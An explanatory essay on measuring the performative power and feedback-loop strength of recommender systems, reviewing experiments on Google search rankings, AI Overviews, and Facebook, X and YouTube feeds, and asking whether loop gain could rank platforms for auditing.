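Hardt and colleagues study what determines P using a simple market in which people change their recorded features to get a favourable decision. If a recommendation is worth 10 to a channel owner and the best alternative is worth 4, the owner will spend up to the difference, 6, on changing the videos to suit the recommender. If distance is measured by the cost of a change, P can't exceed 12, because an owner who has already spent 6 changing the videos in one direction might have to spend 6 changing them in the other.

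A monopoly has the most power when its users have no good alternative. Personalisation increases that power, because a single cut-off affects only the owners close enough to reach it, whereas a separate rule for each owner can push all of them to their limit.

Competition can remove this power completely. In the model, two firms offer interchangeable services and people choose the one that demands less of them. At equilibrium, both firms have lowered their demands as far as they can without losing money. If one then demands more, its users leave for the other instead of changing their features, so P is zero for both firms. This result depends on users switching freely, which a channel owner with a million subscribers on one platform can't do.

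A second result for markets with many firms is more relevant to feedback loops. If ten firms with the same objective split the audience evenly, each has a tenth of the power a monopoly would have. But as the number of firms grows, the model they all settle on approaches one that would be stable for a monopoly, because people still respond to what the firms do collectively. The loop across the whole market could therefore be strong even if every firm's own P were close to zero.

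### From a position effect to a bound

Researchers had measured how an item's position affects clicks long before anyone defined performative power. Hardt and colleagues' discrete display design converts such a measurement into a lower bound on performative power, P.

The design uses a page with two slots, which show the two highest-scoring items in order. Let δ be the largest gap between the top two scores across all viewers. The allowed actions are all updates that change each score by at most δ. One of these updates swaps the top two items for every viewer at once, so P is at least the average effect of the swap. Extending the result from single viewers to the whole audience requires assuming that what one viewer consumes doesn't depend on what the platform shows to others.

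Hardt and colleagues take their example from a 2015 study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam, which compared ads that narrowly won the first slot with ads that narrowly missed it. Moving an ad from slot 2 to slot 1 added 0.0048 clicks per impression to a base of 0.0233, an increase of about 21%. Hardt and colleagues conclude that P is at least 0.0048.

Under their own definition, the bound could be twice as high. They record each viewer's data as a list of probabilities, one for each item and one for clicking nothing, and add up the changes across the list. Because the probabilities sum to 1, a fall of 0.0048 for one item means a net rise of 0.0048 across the others, so the total distance is at least 0.0096. However, the advertising study measured near-ties. The swap in the design includes viewers for whom the two scores are far apart, so applying the figure to all viewers is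 an extrapolation.

### Swapping results on Google

Motivated by the European Commission's case over Google's shopping service, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt designed an experiment to measure performative power (*An engine not a camera*, 2024). They built a Chrome extension called Powermeter. When a participant searched on Google, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds, picked one of seven arrangements at random, and showed the page that way. One arrangement was Google's own. The others swapped two of the top three results, hid the ads or shopping boxes, or did both. Participants who repeated a search saw the same arrangement.

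The experiment ran from September 2023 to January 2024 with 85 participants, and 45,625 clicks remained after cleaning. Google's first result normally got 43% of clicks. When the extension moved it down one place, it got 24%, a loss of 19 percentage points, or 44%. The table shows the first result's loss under each change. The last four rows cover only searches where Google would have shown a shopping box.

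| Change to the page | Share of its clicks that the first result lost |
|---|---|
| Swap with the second result | 44% |
| Swap with the third result | More than 50% |
| Add a shopping box | 23% |
| Add ads and a shopping box | 44% |
| Add a shopping box and swap with the second result | 53% |
| Add ads and a shopping box, and swap with the second result | 66% |

The first two rows are the most reliable. Searches with a shopping box made up only 3.2% of events, or about 1,460 clicks, which leaves roughly 200 for each arrangement if they were evenly spread. The effect of a swap seemed larger on Bing, but that estimate comes from only about 600 searches. The participants were people the researchers knew or contacted personally, so they don't represent search users in general. But the Commission reported in its decision a similar loss for a two-place drop in the UK, which suggests that the size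 of the effect isn't specific to this group.

The extension also appears to have sent a record only when somebody clicked. If a worse order made people give up without clicking, these figures would not reflect that.

Even for a single swap, 0.19 is a lower bound on P, because it is the difference between two averages, while P counts every search that would have ended differently. At least 19 searches in 100 change, but the number could be as high as 43 + 24 = 67 if everyone who would click on the result in first place would ignore it in second, and everyone who would click on it in second place would ignore it in first. The experiment can't determine the actual number within this range, because nobody makes the same search for the first time under both arrangements.

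The gap between this result and the advertising one depends heavily on the units. In clicks per showing, the effect on Google is 40 times as large (0.19 against 0.0048). As a share of the clicks an item gets in first place, the loss is 44% for a search result and about 17% for an ad, a ratio of less than 3.

In every arrangement, the top result got the most clicks. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues infer that all the orders they tested are close to performatively stable. If a ranker were trained on raw clicks, without correcting for position, its data would support whichever of these orders it had shown. Google's order still seems to reflect relevance, since its first result got more clicks at the top than its second or third result did when the extension put them there.

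They also estimate that Google could redirect about 30% of a website's traffic. This assumes that 80% of the site's referrals come from Google, that the site is in one of the top two places for 70% of those, and that the loss is 66% in first place and a fifth less in second. They call the estimate conservative, although it uses the largest loss in the table, which came from a small set of shopping searches that combined ads, a box and a swap.

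### Feeds and AI-written answers

The same kind of tool works on social media. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) is a practical guide to extensions that capture a feed, reorder it and display the result without the platform's cooperation.

*The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) measured how a post's position in a feed affects whether people choose to read it. The researchers showed 585 people screenshots of ten posts from Reddit's "popular" feed and asked them to pick between one and three to read. They rotated the posts so that each one appeared in every position for some participants. Moving a post from the top to somewhere between sixth and tenth place cut its odds of being picked by about 40%. Only 4.6% of participants said position had influenced them, and a post's rank did not significantly affect how relevant, trustworthy or well made they thought it was.

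A 40% cut in odds is a slightly smaller cut in probability. If 20% of people would pick the post at the top, about 13% would pick it lower down. So a fall of five or more places on Reddit reduced a post's chance of being picked by less than a fall of one place reduced a search result's chance on Google. The set-up probably explains part of the gap. Participants had two minutes to choose from a short page, so they could easily see posts they would never have scrolled to in a real feed. The effect is in the same direction as in the search experiment, but 44% shouldn't be used as a general figure for rankings.

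Search engines can now also answer a question above the results. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested the effect of Google's AI-written summaries on 1,065 people in the United States over two weeks. A browser extension left Google unchanged for one group and removed the summaries for another. The two groups made 70,132 searches, of which about 42% triggered a summary or would have if the extension had not removed it. On those searches, people averaged 0.38 clicks per search to unpaid outside results with the summary and 0.61 without it, a reduction of 38%. According to the trade news site PPC Land, a revised draft from June 2026 gives the reduction as 39.8%. On searches that triggered no summary, the two groups behaved alike, as expected.

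Agarwal and Sen don't present this effect as performative power, but it fits the definition if the action is removing the summary. Its size depends on the population chosen. It is about 0.24 clicks per search where a summary would appear, and about 0.10 across all searches.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found a similar difference using a simpler comparison. People clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. The summaries were not randomised, so the gap could reflect which questions trigger them. But the same kind of comparison within Agarwal and Sen's unmodified group (0.38 clicks with a summary and 0.63 without one) gives a 40% reduction, which is close to their experimental result.

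Participants were about as satisfied with their searches whether or not they had the summaries, although the summaries reduced visits to publishers. Hardt and colleagues argue more generally that power is distinct from harm, and that inferring harm from power requires a further argument about who loses what.

### What happens after the click

None of these experiments measured how the clicks affected the next model. The analysis of the Google experiment assumes that how one search's results are arranged doesn't affect how people behave in later searches. The display design assumes that showing something to one viewer doesn't affect others. Both assumptions are sensible for estimating a position effect, but they exclude lasting changes in users and effects that spread through shared training data, which are the two ways a loop would continue. Clicks from 85 people are also far too few to alter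 what Google's ranker learns.

Systems with the same performative power, P, can have almost any loop gain, g. Suppose that raising a result's score by 0.1 moves it from second place to first in a quarter of searches. With the Google effect, its click rate rises by 0.25 × 0.19, or about 0.048, which is 0.48 per unit of score. If retraining passes half of any change in clicks on to the next score, g is 0.24. If the engineers instead correct fully for position, or train only on ratings from paid assessors, g is zero, but P is unchanged.

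*When Predictions Shape Reality* uses a related term, performativity strength, for how much deploying a model changes the data that engineers later use to train or evaluate it. This is closer to loop strength because it counts changed behaviour only if it reaches the log, but it leaves out how those data affect the next model.

Hardt's definition allows data on later behaviour as well as immediate behaviour. An analyst could record what people watch three months after an update, and P would then include whatever the feedback loop had added by that time. But P would combine the update's initial effect with the loop's amplification of it, so a large initial effect with weak amplification could give the same figure as a small one with strong amplification.

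In the sleep-reminder experiment on the Chinese video platform, the extra use lasted for weeks after the boost ended, so an immediate measurement would have missed much of the effect. Luo and colleagues explain this with a model that penalizes changes to the recommendation policy, so weak signals from routine use leave the policy unchanged. Only a stronger signal, such as the responses to a boosted video, triggers an update. If real recommenders work like this, an experiment that made only small changes to the ranking could measure a gain of zero on a platform where a larger change would alter people's feeds for weeks.

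## Do deployed feeds change what people want and believe?

The sleep-reminder experiment couldn't separate a change in viewers from a change in their feeds. Surveys can help, because researchers can change someone's feed and then ask what that person thinks. Most such experiments concern politics, and they measure only the first step of the user route, from exposure to beliefs. For the loop to continue, the new beliefs must also change what people click, and so what the system predicts next.

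### Switching Facebook's algorithm off

Around the 2020 US election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran a set of experiments with outside academics. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave a random group of consenting users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes didn't detectably change.

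A companion experiment reduced how much people saw from sources that shared their politics and also found no effect on attitudes. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, took the project's results as a sign that changing a feed can do little to reduce polarisation.

In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues objected that the study may not have tested Facebook's usual algorithm, because the company had introduced emergency ranking measures around the election. Random assignment still makes the comparison fair for those months. But if the measures made the ranked feed tamer than normal, the usual algorithm could have a larger effect than the study found.

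The participants had also been using the algorithm before the experiment, so switching it off tests whether its earlier effects wear off within three months. Those effects might last longer.

### Switching X's algorithm on

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of switching from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one and of switching back. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. Without X's cooperation, the researchers paid 4,965 active users in the United States to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 1,206 had used the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one. About 85% said they kept to their assigned feed most or all of the time.

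| Outcome after seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of policy priorities matching Republicans' | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Finds criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

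Switching the algorithm on moved a combined index of political attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to move someone from the middle of the sample to about the 55th percentile. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift. Switching the algorithm off moved the index by only 0.02, also in the conservative direction. The published p-value implies an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes anything close to a full reversal. If switching off fully reversed the effect of switching on, the two effects would sum to zero. Their sum is about 2.9 standard errors from zero by the same arithmetic, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the asymmetry. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party.

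The researchers attribute this to people keeping the accounts they had followed. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed about 20% more conservative posts, 3% more liberal ones and 27% more from political activists, but 58% fewer from news organisations. People who switched the algorithm on began following more conservative accounts, especially activists, and those who switched it off didn't drop such accounts.

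Through these new follows, the recommender also changed people's chronological feeds, which it doesn't rank. A browser extension recorded both kinds of feed for a subset of participants. Among those who had switched the algorithm on, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher than in the control group (95% interval 2.6 to 15.5).

This is direct evidence that the accounts people follow carry the algorithm's influence into another feed. The evidence that this explains the lasting opinions is less direct, because nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off. The explanation assumes that long-time users had once responded as the newcomers did, but the groups differed in traits such as age and education. The result held after adjusting for such traits, though Gauthier and colleagues accept that unmeasured differences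 could contribute. PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) quotes Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, as saying they hadn't expected the effects to be so one-sided.

The levels in the table fit the explanation fairly well. After seven weeks, the newcomers' answers were close to those of long-time users, as they would be if the algorithm's effect levelled off within weeks and then lasted. But people had chosen their original feeds, so this part of the comparison isn't randomised.

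Follows may also be only part of the reason. On balance, about 4 in 100 newcomers began following a conservative account, while 7 in 100 moved against Zelensky. Some who already followed such accounts may have added more, but people can also stay persuaded without seeing further posts. X could reset the follow lists in its database, but opinions are held by the users themselves. To separate the effect of follows from lasting persuasion, researchers could switch the algorithm on for seven weeks, switch it off for everyone, and undo the new follows for a random half. If opinions drifted back only in that half, the follows had been sustaining them.

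### Changing the mix of posts

Switching a feed's algorithm on or off changes thousands of posts at once, which could hide the effect of one harmful kind of post. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) varied how much people saw of one kind. A language model scored political posts on X for eight features, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four. The experiment included 1,256 Democrats and Republicans during the 2024 election campaign. After three days with unchanged feeds, a browser extension either moved flagged posts far down participants' feeds or inserted extra ones for seven days. Each version had its own control group.

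People who saw fewer flagged posts warmed towards the other party by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06), while those who saw more cooled by 2.5 degrees (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of change in American partisan hostility. Northeastern Global News reports that the version published in *Science* in 2025 also found shifts of about two degrees.

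The intervals come close to zero, so the sizes of the shifts are uncertain. One treatment cut exposure to flagged posts by 91% and the other raised it by only 23%, yet the shifts were similar. The inserted posts may have had a stronger effect because the extension chose ones that matched the reader's politics, but the estimates are too noisy to tell.

The final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so the study didn't measure whether the warmer feelings lasted. The experiment affected anger and sadness during the week, as measured by short surveys in the feed, but had no significant effect on either in the final survey.

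Changing the recommendations on a copy of YouTube had much less effect. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people. In the three main experiments, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more, each from a menu of four. A slanted menu had three videos on the same side as the last one watched and one on the other side, while a balanced menu had two from each side. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

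Slanted menus raised the share of videos people chose from their own side by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. Opinions hardly moved. The exceptions were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among some moderates on a scale from 0 to 1, both in only one of the three experiments. A fourth experiment gave people sequences of increasingly extreme videos, and the paper reports no detectable polarising effect overall.

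The treatment changed viewing only slightly. With four choices per person, an increase of 6 to 12 percentage points meant that each person watched, on average, a quarter to half of one extra video from their own side. Moderates' opinions responded to whether their first video was liberal or conservative, and some of these estimated effects were two or three times the size of the smallest menu effect the experiments could reliably detect. So videos could persuade people within half an hour, but a modest change in the menu didn't alter viewing enough to affect opinions much.

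Liu and colleagues say that their results don't rule out effects from long exposure or on small, susceptible groups. An earlier draft of their paper, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), also warns that academic experiments can detect only effects above a certain size.

### The viewer's choices and YouTube's

Someone who watches a lot of partisan videos may have sought them out or may have watched what YouTube recommended. Hosseinmardi and colleagues separated these possibilities in 2024 with "counterfactual bots". Each bot replays a real person's viewing history, so that YouTube treats it much like that person, and then picks from the recommendations by a fixed rule. Comparing the bot's later viewing with the person's isolates the effect of the person's own choices.

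*YouTube's algorithm isn't radicalizing people, study finds* (The Brighter Side of News) reports that the bots watched less partisan content on average than the matching users. Manoel Ribeiro, a co-author of the study, concluded that people who followed the recommendations at random would probably watch less radical content than they do now (Brown, 2024, *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*).

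This is good evidence about the next few dozen videos but much weaker evidence about the user route. The method compares the recommender with the user's current tastes, so if years of recommendations had led someone to like partisan videos, it would count that taste as the person's own.

In a second experiment, bots with a partisan viewing history switched to moderate videos. The recommendations beside the video became moderate after about 30 videos, while the home page adjusted more slowly. Past viewing can therefore affect different parts of the same site for different lengths of time.

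Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, studied both the recommendations and the viewers' responses. Their browser extension quietly played balanced news videos in the background every ten minutes, which added them to people's viewing histories. They recruited 2,142 frequent YouTube users and analysed 1,188, of whom 430 received this treatment:

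| News as a share of | Week 1, no change | Weeks 2 and 3, news playing | Week 4, no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 7.9% | 16.4% | 19.0% |
| Videos watched | 4.5% | 18.7% | 8.7% |

The control group's figures stayed below 10%. In week 4, after the extension had stopped playing news, treated users still watched 0.25 more news videos per active day than the control group. They may have developed an interest in news, or the background videos may still have been influencing their recommendations. Deleting those videos from half the histories at the start of week 4 would have distinguished between these explanations. A survey at the end of week 3 found no effect of the extra news on political participation, the accuracy of people's beliefs or polarisation.

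Yu and colleagues also estimated how strongly recommendations and viewing affected each other. A one-point rise in news's share of recommendations led to a 0.16-point rise in its share of viewing the next day. A one-point rise in its share of viewing led to a 0.02-point rise in its share of recommendations the next day. Multiplying these effects gives 0.0032, which looks like a negligible loop gain.

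That product is probably too low, because the regressions hold the previous day's level fixed, which leaves out what carries over from day to day. If, for illustration, nine-tenths of each level carried over, sustained changes would have ten times the effect on each side. The two responses would become 1.6 and 0.2, their product would be 0.32, and the loop would multiply a lasting push by about 1.5. The daily figures also miss people who click on a recommendation the same day. The published estimates therefore fit either a very weak loop or a moderate one. They also concern shares of videos, whereas g concerns scores.

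Tests with 8,600 bots measured only how YouTube's recommendations respond to viewing history. Adding news videos equal to a tenth of a bot's history raised news recommendations by a factor of 1.86, and adding an amount equal to half the history raised them by a factor of 3.64. YouTube can therefore respond strongly to what a person has watched. The 0.02 figure is small partly because one day's viewing is a small part of a person's history.

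Before the intervention, the political and news videos that conservatives watched on YouTube were more slanted than those it recommended to them, averaging 0.56 against 0.25 on a scale where 0 is neutral. Liu and colleagues found that extreme videos on YouTube led to slightly more moderate recommendations. A "rabbit hole", in which each video is more extreme than the last, would therefore require viewers to keep choosing videos more extreme than most of those recommended.

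### A new taste or a new discovery?

A viewer who watches more news than before may like it more, or may simply have found good channels. Similarly, a user can follow an activist they discovered on X without their tastes having changed.

Suppose a viewer expects to enjoy cookery videos at 5 out of 10, and holds this belief about as firmly as if she had watched two of them. A recommender then shows her eight cookery videos, and she enjoys each one at 8 out of 10. Her expectation rises to the weighted average, (2 × 5 + 8 × 8)/10 = 7.4, so she now picks cookery over a travel video that she expects to enjoy at 6. Her taste hasn't changed, since she would have enjoyed the first video just as much a month earlier, but the log looks the same as if her taste for cookery had grown.

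Researchers could distinguish a change in what viewers want from a change in what they believe by asking treated and untreated viewers to watch and rate the same new cookery video, a test that click data can't provide. If the treated viewers had only learned what cookery videos are like, both groups should enjoy it equally.

The problem also affects the penalty on induced preference shifts that Carroll and co-authors proposed in 2022. In simplified form, engineers would choose the recommender with the highest value of

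predicted engagement − λ × predicted distance from the "safe" preferences

The weight λ sets how much engagement the engineers will give up to avoid a shift. Suppose one recommender scores 10 on engagement with a shift of 4, and another scores 8 with a shift of 1. The second is preferred once λ exceeds two-thirds. But a user model that infers preferences from choices would count the cookery viewer's discovery as a shift, so the penalty could favour recommenders that leave people unaware of things they would enjoy. Experiments with randomly assigned feeds could improve the user model's predictions, but solving this problem would require collecting ratings as well as clicks.

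Users can also change their behaviour to train the feed, even when their tastes stay the same. In a 2024 laboratory experiment with a music player, Cen and colleagues told some participants that the algorithm mainly used likes and dislikes, and others that it mainly used listening time. The first group used the like and dislike buttons nearly twice as often. Someone might similarly skip a song they enjoy to avoid getting too many like it, and the log would record a dislike.

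Yu's experiment is evidence that training a feed can work, because recommendations responded to videos that nobody had chosen to watch. It isn't evidence that users behave strategically, because the extension did the training. Another group saw a banner about the benefits of news, with a button leading to YouTube's news section. Only 12.7% clicked the button, and the group's news viewing didn't significantly increase.

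If users act strategically, their responses depend partly on what they believe about the algorithm. A platform that announced it would ignore likes could change the data it collected before it changed any recommendations.

### How much do the null results rule out?

The evidence for small effects is that political attitudes stayed roughly the same after three months without Facebook's algorithm, two weeks of extra news on YouTube, and half an hour of slanted videos. These results are evidence against claims that feeds quickly transform most people's politics, but they are weaker evidence about the effects of years of use.

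Party loyalty, for example, may change too slowly for these experiments to detect. Suppose a feed would eventually shift it by 0.3 standard deviations, with 1% of the remaining shift happening each week. The shift would be 0.02 after seven weeks and 0.28 after five years. The X experiment's estimate for partisanship and hostility has a margin of error of about 0.035, so it would have missed the seven-week shift. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, the University of St.Gallen's summary of the study, likewise suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

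Short trials can also overstate a feed's lasting effects. The anger in Piccardi's experiment seems to have faded almost at once, and a warmer feeling towards the other party might have disappeared a week later. Extrapolating beyond a trial requires knowing whether its effects build up or wear off, but none of these experiments followed attitudes for months after the feed returned to normal.

Another reply is that the experiments change one person's feed but not everyone else's. A user who switches to a chronological feed still reads posts by people who use the algorithm. Suppose the algorithm directly moves each person's opinion by 1 unit, and each person also moves by 0.6 of the average shift among the people they follow. Giving the algorithm to one user then shifts that user's opinion by 1 unit, but giving it to everyone shifts each person's opinion by 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 units. Experiments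 on individuals can't measure the true carry-over between people, which could be much smaller than 0.6, or negative if people react against what their friends post.

Leaving a platform is a stronger treatment than changing its feed. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarised. In another experiment, during the 2020 election, deactivation reduced reported support for Trump, though the result missed the preregistered threshold. These results fit the explanation for X, because deactivation removes the influence of the accounts people still follow, but it also removes everything else about Facebook.

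The experiments also differ in how much of the feedback loop they include:

| Study | Length of treatment | Can people's responses change what they see later? |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Three months | Mainly through whom they follow, since the treated feed is chronological |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Seven weeks | Yes, through follows and X's live algorithm |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Seven days | Yes, but the extension keeps reordering the feed |
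| Liu and colleagues | 23 minutes on average | Only by a fixed rule based on the last video |
| Counterfactual bots | A sequence of videos | Yes, through viewing history, but no person responds |
| Yu and colleagues | Two weeks | Yes, through viewing history |

The experiments on X's and YouTube's live systems probably include full feedback cycles with retraining, since both companies presumably updated their models during those weeks, but none of the studies measures what retraining contributed. As in the sleep-reminder experiment, treated and control users share one model, so comparing them captures only the effects of changes in a person's own mind, follows and history, not effects through the model's weights. To measure the effects through the weights, a platform would have to train separate models on separate groups' data, as in the data-diverted tests, and then survey the people in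 each group.

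## Could loop strength be used to rank systems by influence?

The experiments on X, Facebook and YouTube each produced figures for one platform. A regulator who could afford to audit only three platforms out of fifty would need a way to compare all fifty, and might start with researchers' published schemes for grading AI systems. Most of these schemes cover agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for a user, such as browsing websites, running code or moving money. The schemes tend to grade a system by how much it can do without a person's approval, and a recommender can do very little except rank items.

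### How existing schemes grade a recommender

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), from Google DeepMind, rates autonomy from 0 (no AI) to 5 (a fully autonomous agent). Using a search engine is level 1. Getting most of one's entertainment through a sophisticated recommender is level 2, where the AI plays a substantial part but only when a person invokes it. The paper doesn't equate a low level with low risk. Its example risks for level 2 include radicalisation and targeted manipulation, and it argues that the interface, the task and the user also affect risk.

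Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Information Seeking*, propose a scale for recommenders from L0 to L6, with ordinary rankers at L0 and teams of cooperating agents at L5. A prototype with five cooperating agents and a hundred test users would therefore score far above a ranker that fills the home page for a billion people. Lin and colleagues also contrast agents that adapt during a session with ordinary recommenders, which engineers train offline and update periodically. Periodic retraining completes the feedback loop, but this contrast makes it look like a limitation. *The Future is Agentic* (2025) likewise doesn't count a fixed ranking pipeline as an agent, even if a language model does the ranking.

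Some measures of agents don't apply to recommenders. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys ways to evaluate agents, including a Tool Dexterity Index that divides a system's scores for using tools by its number of opportunities to use them. A system with no tools would have no such opportunities, so its index would be undefined.

Other scales depend on the role of the person overseeing the system. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) has five levels, from a user who directs every action to one who can only monitor the agent or switch it off. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. *Recursive Governance* (2026), which takes its examples from finance, has an autonomy score that runs from 1, if a person approves every action, to 5, if nobody reviews individual actions. It isn't obvious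 who oversees a recommender, so it could score 1 because the viewer approves each video by clicking on it, or 5 because no employee reviews the individual lists.

The 5 seems closer to the truth because a viewer's click is a weak check on the ranking. Someone who approves an agent's payment sees the payment and can refuse it, whereas a viewer sees the ten videos on the screen but not the thousands that the system left out. In the Reddit experiment, fewer than 5% of people thought that a post's position had influenced them.

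In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade a system's efficacy from E.0 to E.5 by combining how much it can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. A system that affects the world only through people's decisions gets one grade lower than a system with the same degree of impact on physical objects. A recommender that made substantial and lasting changes would get E.3, the same grade as a machine with a limited physical effect, whereas some other schemes put recommenders near the bottom. The grade doesn't account for how many people a system reaches, although a footnote suggests scale as a possible addition. Like the other grades, it is a judgement about design and setting, and it doesn't measure any link of the feedback loop.

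In another footnote, they come closer by suggesting that a system's control be measured by its "empowerment", its capacity to influence its own future inputs through its actions. A recommender's future inputs include its users' clicks, so this nearly describes the loop. But empowerment measures how much a system could influence its inputs, whether or not those inputs affect its next predictions. If engineers threw away every click, the recommender could still have high empowerment, but the loop gain g would be zero.

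### The argument for using loop strength

The case for ranking recommenders by their loops has four premises:

1. Auditors should look hardest at the systems that influence people most.
2. A system can have a lot of influence even if it can only order a list.
3. Some of that influence builds up through the training data, so neither a list of permissions nor a short test would reveal it.
4. Loop strength measures the part that builds up.

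Good evidence shows that ordering a list is enough to influence people. Google's first result lost 44% of its clicks when a browser extension moved it down one place. The evidence that influence builds up over time is weaker, but on a large video platform, the advantage of the model trained on an exploring group's log kept growing for three months.

The step from these premises to a ranking is weak. If loop strength measures only part of a system's influence, ranking systems by loop strength may give a different order from ranking them by total influence.

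Some people would also reject the first premise, for instance by arguing that existing law already covers much of the harm. A company that sells dangerous products or misleads its customers can face legal action whatever autonomy grade its software has. This argument is reasonable for injuries with an identifiable cause, but weaker for the harms that Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, call systemic and delayed, where each decision seems unimportant but the total effect is large. Their example is a rent-setting algorithm that may have contributed to higher rents across the United States. They think social media platforms warrant caution because of their scale, but acknowledge evidence on both sides about the harm the platforms do.

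Another objection is that reach alone would be enough to rank systems by influence. User numbers are easy to collect, and some laws already use them as thresholds.

### Three invented systems

Suppose three video platforms each promote travel videos by a fixed amount and keep the promotion in place. On each platform, the promotion initially raises travel videos' share of what people see by one percentage point. The first shift is the extra time an average user spends on travel videos before the system retrains. If viewing time changes in proportion to the score and g stays constant, the long-run shift is the first shift times 1/(1 − g).

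| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 1 billion | 100 million |
| First shift per user, minutes a day | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Loop gain g | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Long-run shift per user, minutes a day | 10 | 1.4 | 6 |
| Long-run shift for all users, million minutes a day | 100 | 1,429 | 600 |

The platforms rank A, B, C by gain; A, C, B by long-run change per user; and B, C, A by total minutes. A ranking by loop strength would therefore put the platform with the smallest total effect first.

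In this example, ranking the systems by first shift alone gives the same order as ranking them by total minutes, so measuring g doesn't change the order. The first shifts add up to 20 million minutes for A, 1,000 million for B and 600 million for C. A's gain would have to exceed 0.986 for A to overtake B. One platform can easily have a hundred times as many users as another, while even a gain of 0.8 multiplies the first shift by only 5.

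The gain matters more for the change per user. A test that ended before the first retraining would show a change of 6 minutes for C and 2 for A, but A's long-run effect is larger. The short test captures all of C's long-run effect, 70% of B's and only a fifth of A's. Loop strength is therefore more useful for correcting short experiments than for ranking platforms by influence.

### Days matter as well as cycles

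After a temporary disturbance, a fraction g of the effect remains after each cycle. The time it takes to halve is

half-life = cycle length × ln(0.5)/ln(g)

At a gain of g = 0.9, the half-life is about 6.6 retraining cycles. That is about a week for a system retrained daily and over half a year for one retrained monthly, but the two would tie in a ranking by gain.

Whether the monthly system is more dangerous depends on how long the disturbance lasts. Suppose a faulty update makes people watch one extra minute of conspiracy videos for a single day. With daily retraining, they watch an extra 0.9 minutes the next day, 0.81 the day after, and so on, which adds up to 9 minutes. With monthly retraining on the past month's data, the bad day is a thirtieth of the training data, so people watch an extra 0.03 minutes a day throughout the next month, 0.027 a day the month after, and so on, which also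 adds up to 9 minutes.

The total effect is the same, but the monthly system spreads most of it over two years, in daily amounts too small for almost any experiment to detect. If the fault lasted for a full retraining cycle on each system, the monthly one would have about thirty times the total effect. An auditor would therefore want to know how quickly a platform notices and fixes its mistakes, as well as how often it retrains.

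With a negative gain of g = −0.9, a disturbance also takes 6.6 cycles to halve in size, but it changes direction every cycle, and the loop cuts the effect of a steady push roughly in half. Such a system would rank near the top by persistence but near the bottom by amplification.

### Comparing unlike systems

The gain's one advantage as a common scale is that it has no units, because it is a change in score divided by a change in score. Gains are comparable even if one platform scores videos from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 100.

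Near a loop's resting point, this remains true even if the two scales have different shapes. One platform might record a click probability, p, and the other its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The conversion multiplies small changes in this cycle's score and the next one's by the same factor, so it leaves g unchanged. Away from the resting point, the factors differ. If the prediction is moving from 0.5 to 0.9 in one cycle, a g of 0.3 measured in probabilities becomes 0.83 measured in log-odds. To compare g, platforms would have to test their systems in a settled state or agree on a scale.

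However, gain can vary between topics on the same platform. Suppose platform P has a gain of 0.95 for a niche topic that makes up 0.1% of viewing and 0.2 for everything else, while platform Q has a gain of 0.6 throughout. P ranks higher by highest gain, but Q ranks higher by average multiplier weighted by viewing, at 2.5 compared with about 1.3 for P. The niche topic might still deserve an auditor's attention if it were, say, extreme dieting.

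The first shift and the long-run shift do have units, and an extra minute of video, an extra purchase and an extra song can't be compared directly. Dividing each effect by the natural variation between users removes the units but can distort the ranking. Suppose a change adds 6 minutes of viewing on each of two platforms, and viewing times have a standard deviation of 60 minutes on the first and 20 on the second. The standardised effects are 0.1 and 0.3, so the second platform would look three times as influential only because its users are more alike. It would be safer to rank video services and shops separately.

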